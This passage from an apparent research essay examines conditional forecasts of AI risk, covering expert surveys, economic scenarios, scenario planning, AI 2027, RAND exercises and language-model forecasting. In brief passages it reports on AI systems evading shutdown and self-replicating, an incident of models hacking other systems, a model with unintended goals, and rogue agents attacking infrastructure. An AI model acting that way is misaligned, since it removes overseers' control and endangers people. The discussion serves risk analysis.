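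In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute studied how the two camps differ. According to its summary, it recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them debate for eight weeks in 2023. At the start, the median concerned participant gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

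The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments, but a real demonstration would make them more concerned. If nobody found such abilities by 2030, the concerned group would worry less, because AI would have improved for years without becoming dangerous in this way.

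Even so, the institute expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair. The law of total probability explains much of this. If a sceptic gives a catastrophe a 0.12% chance, no condition to which she gives at least a 10% chance can raise that forecast above 1.2%. Only an event she thinks unlikely could bring it near 20%.

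The forecast's deadline affected the two groups' disagreement more than any single piece of evidence did. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as a major fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. So two people who disagree about the risk "by 2100" under a given leader may mostly be disagreeing about timing.

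### Growth and jobs at three speeds

Karger and colleagues asked what would happen to the US economy if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

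The final sample included 69 economists, whose forecasts were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario (average) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 (median) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment in 2030 (median) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The growth forecasts are consistent with one another. Weighting the forecasts for the three scenarios by each scenario's probability gives 2.47%, almost exactly the economists' overall forecast. Some gap would have been acceptable because medians don't combine as exactly as averages do, but a large one would have suggested that the forecasts were inconsistent.

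Karger and colleagues also checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that their conditional forecasts didn't contradict their overall one. They contacted people whose answers failed either check and let them revise their answers, but the changes had little effect on the group's forecasts.

Some contradictions are harder to see. A forecaster might give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect growth to be 3 points higher if it happens. The gap between her scenarios alone implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so if she says her overall uncertainty is only 1 point, her answers can't all be right. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of economists' answers failed a test like this, and the team left them out of its analysis of uncertainty.

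The expected effects on jobs were larger over the long run. By 2050, the economists expected 55.0% of adults to be working or looking for work if progress was rapid and 59.2% if it was slow, compared with about 62% now. Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid progress would mean roughly 10 million fewer people in the labour force. But they warn that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too, so the gap is confounded and doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

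Selection bias is another concern, since only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey. The economists who took part were more junior and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for this made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents with similar careers.

### How much would knowing the leader help?

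The study also measured where the uncertainty in the forecasts came from. Each economist gave a middle estimate of growth, a low one with a 10% chance of being too high, and a high one with a 10% chance of being too low, both overall and for rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of answers. They then worked out what each economist must believe about the other two scenarios combined, and split the total variance for growth up to 2030 into parts:

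| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 5.1% |

An economist who learned whether progress had been rapid would therefore be almost as unsure about growth as before. The variance would fall by only about 5%, and the standard deviation would fall from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46.

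The 5.1% is probably a little low, because the calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario. When all three scenarios are separated, the median forecasts imply a share of 8% or 9%. That is still far less than the share from the economists' uncertainty within each scenario.

Conditioning on who leads would probably help even less than conditioning on the pace of progress. In the earlier example with developers A and B, A led in 80% of fast futures and 20% of slow ones. If the leader is connected to growth only through the pace of progress, knowing who leads would remove about 36% as much of the variance in growth as knowing the pace, which is less than 2% of the total on the study's figures. The leader could matter more if it affected growth in some other way, such as by charging high prices or keeping its best models to itself.

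Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about economic growth within a given scenario made up 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios were, or how effects differed across them, made up only 0.3%. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about what it would do to the economy.

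They acknowledge that two economists may picture different things when they read "rapid". One might imagine excellent software and clumsy robots, while the other might imagine both improving together. Some apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI. "Developer A leads" is much vaguer than a detailed description of what AI can do, so the problem would be worse for questions about leadership unless they specified the size of the lead and what the leading models could do.

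*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a different balance for the first LEAP surveys. Across all the questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The balance therefore seems to depend on the question, so the split for economic growth may not apply to AI accidents.

### What LEAP says about companies and disasters

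The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. Its questions about companies treat them as a group. In late 2025, the median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Experts also gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with no more than five employees would each be worth $10 billion. These forecasts suggest that the future leader might be tiny or not exist yet, which is another reason to include an "other" branch.

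In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. When asked to assume that such a disaster would happen by 2050, the experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. For the median expert, this implies roughly a 31% chance of such a disaster by 2035.

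The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much worse catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's forecasts depended heavily on the pace of AI progress up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A fivefold difference matters a lot to a government, but knowing the pace of progress would hardly reduce the uncertainty about what will happen. If slow and rapid progress were equally likely, the pace would explain less than 3% of the variance in whether a catastrophe happens by 2100, because a catastrophe is unlikely either way. The small shares in the economic study therefore don't prove that conditional forecasts are useless, since a condition can explain very little of the variance and still be important for deciding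 what to do.

These forecasts also provide an estimate of how much the pace of progress affects the risk, which the example with A and B lacked. Suppose rapid progress has a 30% chance if A leads and a 10% chance if B leads, and leave the moderate scenario aside. With the figures for 2100, the chance of a catastrophe is 4.4% if A leads and 2.8% if B leads, even if the two companies are equally careful. If a panel were asked about A and B, only a gap larger than 1.6 points between its answers would suggest that it thinks the companies themselves differ.

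The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panellists also associated rapid AI progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy. If questions about which developer leads covered only disasters, they would leave out such benefits and make any company that speeds up AI look bad.

The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models, though many people would call it a safety restriction.

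### A share of votes is not a probability

In its first survey, LEAP asked experts about the same three speeds of AI progress. The experts estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. Their average estimate was 23%, which the institute originally reported as the chance they gave rapid progress.

The two can be very different. A panellist who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "moderate" and 40% "rapid" should answer 40% for "rapid", although she is sure that most of the panel won't choose it. Another panellist, who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, might expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. She should answer 21.5% (10% × 80% + 90% × 15%), which is more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress.

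Critics pointed this out in late 2025. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits a blogger called titotal with explaining the error and raising it with the institute, which corrected both its report and the post. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The institute asked the question this way because a vote in 2030 gives a definite answer that it can score, and because the approach is related to reciprocal scoring. In the later economic study, it asked for the chance that a panel would judge each scenario to be the best match.

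The mistake would also affect any forecast that used 23% as a weight. If moderate progress is again left out, LEAP's catastrophe figures for 2100 imply an overall risk of 3.8% with a 23% chance of rapid progress, and 2.8% with a 10% chance. Asking "what share of experts will say that Anthropic is leading?" could cause the same confusion, since 40% of the votes might mean that Anthropic narrowly wins or that it is certain to lose.

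Another criticism was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, so people who expected less had no scenario that fit their view. One of the report's authors replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that other panellists thought AI had already reached that level. But if people with very different expectations choose the same scenario, a forecast conditional on it averages over very different worlds.

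Wording strongly affects forecasts of rare disasters. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. When the survey instead asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Experts may be less sensitive to wording, but if a panel were asked about one leader in percentages and another in odds, the format alone could produce a large difference between the forecasts.

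### How good is their record?

Panels have often underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other AI tests.

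These forecasts were unconditional, but their errors matter for conditional ones. If experts underestimate the pace of progress, they assign too low a probability to the rapid scenario, and their overall forecasts will be wrong even if every conditional forecast is right. Experts who failed to foresee rapid progress may also misjudge its effects, though a forecaster can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about what follows from it.

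None of these conditional forecasts about AI seems to have been scored yet. No one can judge which of the three speeds of progress occurred until the end of 2030, and forecasts that assumed the other two can't be scored. The institute can check the remaining forecasts of growth and unemployment soon afterwards, but not those of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues say they don't know whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. The institute has also tried their method on baseball games, which give results quickly, but McCaslin and colleagues leave a comparison with the AI results to future work.

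They suggest asking the same forecasters again as their questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds by as much as they predicted. Some of that could begin before 2030. For example, the condition about a power-seeking AI covers a developer that has to disable an expensive system after it hacks into other systems. OpenAI's July 2026 incident at Hugging Face arguably qualifies, if stopping the models counts as disabling them. The superforecasters said that such an event would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 2.4 on average, and the institute could now ask whether their estimates rose by that much. This would test how well they predict changes in their own estimates, but not whether those estimates are right.

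None of the panel forecasts in these studies is conditional on a named developer leading. The closest is conditional on an announcement by a named developer. One of the platform questions in *Conditional Trees* was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. The superforecasters estimated how such an announcement would change the risk of extinction, and their answers implied that it would resolve 0.28% of their uncertainty.

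## What can scenario planning add?

Forecasters can only give probabilities for conditions that someone has thought to ask about. Scenario planning helps people think of those conditions. Planners write several contrasting stories about the future and work out how well they would cope in each, usually without estimating how likely each one is.

### How planners use scenarios

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. After the Second World War, strategists had no past war between nuclear powers to learn from, so Kahn wrote imaginary ones to give officials "ersatz experience". The oil company Shell made scenarios popular in business. In the early 1970s, its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a future in which oil-exporting countries forced up the price of oil. When the price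 roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, Shell's managers had already discussed what to do. But much of the evidence that this helped Shell comes from its own former planners, and companies whose scenarios were useless had less reason to write about them.

Planners usually begin by listing forces that could shape the future. They pick two that are important and uncertain, take the extremes of each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. They test their plans against all four stories and choose early signs that would show which one is coming true. For AI leadership, the two forces could be how far ahead the leading developer is and how strictly governments control AI. One story would describe a developer far ahead with little oversight, and another a close race under strict rules.

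A forecaster tries to be accurate, while a scenario planner tries to be ready for several futures. Suppose a foundation can either fund safety work at developer A or campaign for industry-wide rules, and it rates the likely results from 0 to 10:

| Plan | A is far ahead | The race is close |
|---|---|---|
| Work with A | 10 | 1 |
| Campaign for rules | 6 | 6 |

A scenario planner would probably recommend the campaign, because it does reasonably well in both futures. A forecaster would point out that working with A is better on average if A has more than a 56% chance of being far ahead. If the chance were 80%, working with A would score 8.2 on average, so the foundation would give up 2.2 points by choosing the campaign.

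### Does it improve judgement?

A scenario that never happens doesn't count against the planner who wrote it, so researchers have mostly tested how scenarios affect people's judgement. The results are mixed. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This probably helps, because most people's ranges are too narrow. Meissner and Wulf reported in 2013 that the wording of a choice had less influence on management students who had done a scenario exercise.

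Phadnis and colleagues ran three field experiments, published in 2015, with experts judging long-term investments in their own field. Using several scenarios didn't consistently raise or lower the experts' confidence. They became more confident in an investment after seeing it do well in a scenario, and less confident after seeing it do badly. They also moved towards more flexible options, as planners would hope, although flexibility isn't always worth its cost.

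In his long study of political experts, published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that imagining scenarios could make forecasts worse. After experts imagined various ways a country's future could unfold, they gave high probabilities to so many outcomes that the totals exceeded 100%, even though only one could happen. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, made this mistake most.

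### Why a detailed story seems likely

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The estimates averaged 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, even though the second event is just one way the first could happen.

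This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes it easier to imagine, and people treat what they can easily imagine as likely. But each extra step can only make a story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance.

Listing possibilities separately can also raise their total estimated probability, an effect known as unpacking. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the US had a natural cause. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Similarly, if a platform asks about an accident under each of six possible AI leaders, the joint probabilities may add up to more than the same forecasters' overall estimate.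 The larger total isn't necessarily the wrong one, since the list may remind people of dangers they had overlooked. Schoemaker even suggested that planners use the appeal of a good story to counteract overconfidence.

### Attaching questions to stories

Scoblic and Tetlock want to combine scenario planning with forecasting by giving each scenario a cluster of short-term questions that forecasters can answer and be scored on. They use RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, which range from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". Their questions for the first include whether China would control a certain island in the South China Sea at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Each question has to be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

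The questions are short-term because even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. The forecasts can also provide a warning before anything happens. If good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance that China will take the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can prepare.

A question is useful if its likely answer differs between scenarios. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, and the chance that a question resolves "yes" is 60% in the first and 20% in the second. A "yes" then raises the chance of the first scenario from 50% to 75%, and a "yes" to a second, independent question of the same kind raises it to 90%. If both answers have the same cause, the second adds little, which is why Scoblic and Tetlock want varied questions in each cluster.

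But the 60% and 20% are themselves conditional forecasts, and nobody can score them properly because no real future will match a scenario exactly. A platform can check its forecasters' predictions about the island, but not their judgments of what the island indicates about 2050. Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate their proposal but don't test it.

RAND and Metaculus have since turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman break each scenario into its main causes, then into observable signals, and then into questions, which they filter by value of information. When a question has a surprising answer, the planners revise the scenario.

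### From four stories to policy forecasts

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tried a similar approach at a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and specialists in AI and policy. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how quickly AI advanced, whether one or many developers led, and whether companies and countries cooperated.

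| Scenario | Who is ahead | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pause Perdures | A small group of developers | Society stops AI at about the level of GPT-5 |
| Gatekeeper | An international non-governmental organisation | It runs the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals |
| Accelerando, Diminuendo | Several competing companies | People hand over more and more decisions to AI, and the population starts to fall |
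| Crash on Takeoff | A very cautious developer | Another company secretly uses a weaker AI to improve itself, and humanity dies out |

In the last scenario, the leader is careful, but a company trailing it causes the disaster. A question about accidents involving the leader's own models would not cover that disaster.

The specialists listed developments that could lead to each scenario and ranked them. The organisers then matched the top 20 or so with possible government policies and agreements between developers, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Five or six people answered each question on average. Metaculus published the median forecasts, including these:

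| Outcome | Condition | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US limits computing power for AI training by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe comes first | 30% | 10% |
| AI agents repeatedly improve themselves | Rules stop models from calling themselves through developers' interfaces | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents repeatedly improve themselves | The same rules, plus a ban on openly releasing powerful models | 60% | 90% |

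Participants were most optimistic about the interface rules, but their forecasts imply that these rules would do little without the ban. They gave the interface rules a 7% chance by 2027 and both policies together a 5% chance, which leaves 2% for the interface rules alone. They put the chance of self-improvement at 67% if the interface rules are in place, with or without the ban, and at 60% if both policies are. This implies a chance of about 85% with the interface rules alone, which would cut the risk by only about 5 points. Medians from such small groups needn't fit together exactly, so participants may not have believed that the interface rules alone would do so little.

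Metaculus also treated the gaps between the forecasts as a guide to which policies would work. But a government that had passed these rules would probably be more worried about AI and might be doing other things to control it, so some of the gap could be due to those differences rather than the rules.

The first row relies on a flawed definition. A disaster counted as a "moderate catastrophe" if it led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. This guarantees some government reaction, and it is so easy to meet that participants gave such a catastrophe an 80% chance of happening by 2030.

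One group wrote a detailed history for "The Pause Perdures". It correctly described OpenAI developing GPT-5 in mid-2025, but it also placed Chinese developers at least five years behind. GPT-5 was likely to arrive in most other futures too, so its release on schedule was hardly a reason to trust the rest of the story.

### AI 2027 and its fictional leader

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe one possible future in much more detail. They repeatedly asked what would happen next, and started again many times until they had a story they found plausible. In the web version, they give "predictive accuracy" as their goal, so the work is closer to a forecast than most scenarios are.

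In *AI 2027*, the leading developer is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses AI to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented the company to avoid singling out a real one. The scenario therefore describes what happens if some company has a substantial lead, and it can't help a reader compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

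"AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has two endings, and OpenBrain leads in both. They diverge when the company has to decide what to do about Agent-4, its most capable model, which has goals its developers didn't intend. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The US then combines its leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more resources, and outside researchers help build a safer model whose reasoning people can monitor. A small group of company leaders and officials ends up with enormous power.

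The slowdown ending includes a shutdown, something like a merger, outside oversight and a new model design, so comparing the two endings can't show which of these prevents the disaster. Forecasters could use conditional questions to vary one factor at a time, for example by asking how likely a catastrophe is if OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 but the projects stay separate.

### What the authors have revised

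The size of the lead was one of the first details of AI 2027 to look wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. A commenter objected that Lifland and Kokotajlo hadn't said which company was ahead, and that different companies now led in different areas.

A company that is nine months ahead can stop for three months and still be in front, which a company one month ahead can't do. In January, the group had already published a scenario with a closer race, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), with two rivals just one month behind OpenBrain.

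Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

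By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They thought the scenario was roughly right to place the best Chinese models about six months behind, but its prediction that China would start bringing its AI companies together in mid-2026 seemed to have failed.

They also admitted that they hadn't been clear about what their forecasts assumed. Their published material suggested they had allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Their forecasts are now explicitly conditional on AI advancing as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI's pauses this year arguably mean the condition has already failed. If fully automated coding arrives later than they expect, it will be hard to tell whether they were wrong about the technology or developers chose to slow down.

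The group's next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a future that the group may not consider likely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for the US and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

### Turning the story into questions

The play-money market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* shows how quickly a plausible story becomes unlikely as it includes more predictions. At one point, traders gave five of the predictions chances of 70%, 67%, 57%, 45% and 13%. If the five were independent, the chance of all five coming true would be 1.6%. They are probably related, which would make the chance higher, but it can't exceed 13%, the chance traders gave to China nationalising AI research.

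The market's creator left out questions that nobody could settle, such as whether OpenAI was secretly using an advanced model for its own research. Conditional questions based on the scenario have similar difficulties:

| Step in *AI 2027* | Possible conditional question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain is months ahead | If the top developer is at least three months ahead at the end of 2027, will it pause training for a month or more in 2028? | Measuring a lead in months |
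| China brings its AI companies together | If China merges its main AI projects by the end of 2027, will the US combine any of its own within a year? | The condition will probably never happen |
| OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 has the wrong goals | If a leading developer discovers this about its best model, will it stop using the model within 30 days? | The developer may keep the discovery secret |
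| AI kills everyone | None | Nobody would be left to score it |

The third question is closest to the point where the two endings diverge. Changing "discovers" to "announces" would make it possible to settle the question, but developers that announce such a discovery are probably more likely to act on it.

### Playing through a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people act out a scenario and have to make decisions. RAND has run many about advanced AI. Girven, who works on them, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

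*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise. Players took the roles of senior US security officials after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

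The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted to work with China quickly to stop the AI from spreading. They couldn't easily do both. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

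"How will the US respond to a serious AI incident?" may be too broad a question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the US will cooperate with China if officials blame China, and 70% if they blame an AI. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that they blame an AI and a 40% chance that they blame China, her overall forecast is 44%, which is far from her forecast in either case.

Another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), changed which country seemed to be ahead. Players first heard that China would spend $200 billion to develop AGI within a year, then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's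 lead for an understanding with China. A forecast of what the US would do if China led therefore depends partly on how valuable officials think a lead is.

These exercises are good for revealing conditions that a question-writer might overlook, such as who gets the blame, but they are poor evidence of how likely each response is. Only 17 of the 50 or so players in the cyberattack exercise were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. Even if all four groups had made the same choice, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 47% of similar groups would do so.

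The rules of a game can also affect its results. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race, companies usually end up racing, and governments that fall behind sometimes attack to stop the leader. Players might behave differently if the designers made cooperation easier or penalized attacks more heavily.

Organisers can test how a condition affects players by varying it at random. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, did this in 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* reports that changing how much AI a rival power used had no observable effect on the players' strategy in a crisis. A similar exercise could give every group the same crisis and randomly assign whether developer A or developer B leads. Random assignment would remove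 confounding, but the organisers would learn only how the leader's identity affects people in a game.

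## Can language models make conditional forecasts where markets are thin?

A language model can forecast without anyone to bet against, so it can cover branches too unlikely to attract traders. Forecasting ten outcomes for each of the first section's 24 combinations of leader, merger and warning shot would take 240 forecasts, or $1,920 at $8 each. Updating them all every day for a year would cost about $700,000, less than a third of the $2.5 million subsidy that might make research worthwhile in a market on a single outcome.

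Companies already sell such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a system that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition the customer supplies. In one example, the customer asks for five AI labs' revenue in 2027 if controls on computing exports tighten. The guide gives no accuracy figures.

Models could also trade. *Prediction Markets and AI Diffusion*, a 2024 essay, suggests having them place hundreds of tiny bets on behalf of people whose writing they have read. This would make research cheap enough for a trader who expects to earn only $1 from an unlikely branch. But her money would be tied up for just as long, so the lost interest could still put her off.

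### Level with the best people on ordinary questions

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on questions about events that haven't happened yet. In its first round, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best model had 0.122, which was about as good as a survey of the public (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024).

By July 2026, language models had almost closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'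 services, but the institute also acknowledges the problem.

Metaculus compares people and models on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That gap could easily be chance (p = 0.94), and it is down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

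These results all concern ordinary questions. In the spring round, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a share offering by mid-March.

### What happens without a price to copy

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and entrants can see the crowd's forecast from ten days before their own is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the crowd forecast they saw. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

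The institute also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71.

A question about an accident under an unlikely AI leader has no market price for a system to copy. The best systems would probably score well above 51.5 without a price, because they can search for news and the basic models can't. Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in the spring round, and the bots still came close. But a system may do worse where markets are thin than it has on popular questions.

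Prices can also influence a model during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* describes small models trained to match the prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest markets. That method requires busy markets, and a model trained this way will also learn the errors in their prices.

### The evidence on conditional questions

In 2024, Karger and colleagues also paired ForecastBench's questions and asked models for the chance of each combination of answers. To forecast these well, a model has to recognise that a stock-market record is related to a recession but not to a Spanish World Cup win.

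Models did significantly worse on these questions. When Karger and colleagues included them, the best model scored 0.130 and superforecasters scored 0.076. The superforecasters didn't answer the paired questions. Instead, the team multiplied their separate forecasts, which assumes that the events in every pair are unrelated.

Those models are now very old. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, and that models again did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The models didn't seem to fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to thought that models had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. The institute expects to have better measurements in a few months.

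Its researchers are also testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, which lets them observe every branch and measure what the decision caused. Nobody can do this with the real AI race. A good result would show that models can reason about conditions, but not that they understand AI developers.

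### Do the answers fit together?

Anyone can immediately check a model's conditional forecasts for consistency, because by definition P(A and B) must equal P(A) × P(B | A).

Suppose a model estimates a 25% chance that a developer leads, and a 20% chance of an accident if that developer leads. In a separate conversation, the same model estimates an 8% chance that the developer leads and an accident follows. The first two answers imply that this chance is 5%, so at least one of the three answers is wrong. Dividing 8% by 25% gives a 32% chance of an accident if the developer leads, compared with the 20% the model gave when asked directly.

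If these were market prices, a trader could make a certain profit of $3. She could sell 100 joint contracts for $8 and reproduce their payouts at a net cost of $5, by paying $20 for 100 called-off contracts and receiving $15 for 20 contracts that pay if the developer does not lead.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency in 15 models by the profit a trader could make from a "Dutch book", a set of bets that wins in every case. They asked about the next day's return on a share, usually with one question per conversation. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.3% chance of a small rise, and an 81.7% chance of one or the other. The last figure should have been 78.3%, so a trader could have guaranteed herself 1.1 cents for every dollar staked.

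The most consistent model allowed an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar, and the least consistent allowed 20 cents. For the most consistent model, adding questions about two shares together raised the profit by another 0.24 cents, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. These errors have little effect when the condition is likely, but when it has a 3% chance, a 1.1-point error in the joint forecast changes the implied conditional forecast by 37 points. Asking for the conditional forecast directly and using the joint one as a check is therefore safer.

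Andrews and Sarkar found that more consistent models were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. They note that Paleka and colleagues found a positive relationship in 2025. Some of the models may have seen the share returns during training, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

Correcting an inconsistency improves forecasts much less than this correlation might suggest. In the example with the share, moving each of the three forecasts by 1.1 points makes them consistent but improves their combined Brier score by only 0.0004, whatever happens to the share. Consistency is probably more useful for identifying capable models than for improving weak ones.

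A model's forecasts can also be consistent but badly wrong. If it gives every developer the same 1% chance of causing an accident, its answers will pass any consistency check. FutureSearch's system forecasts both branches together to make them fit, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Models could also read evidence that no trader can see. In June 2026, Abaluck proposed that regulators use them as "evaluators" inside AI developers:

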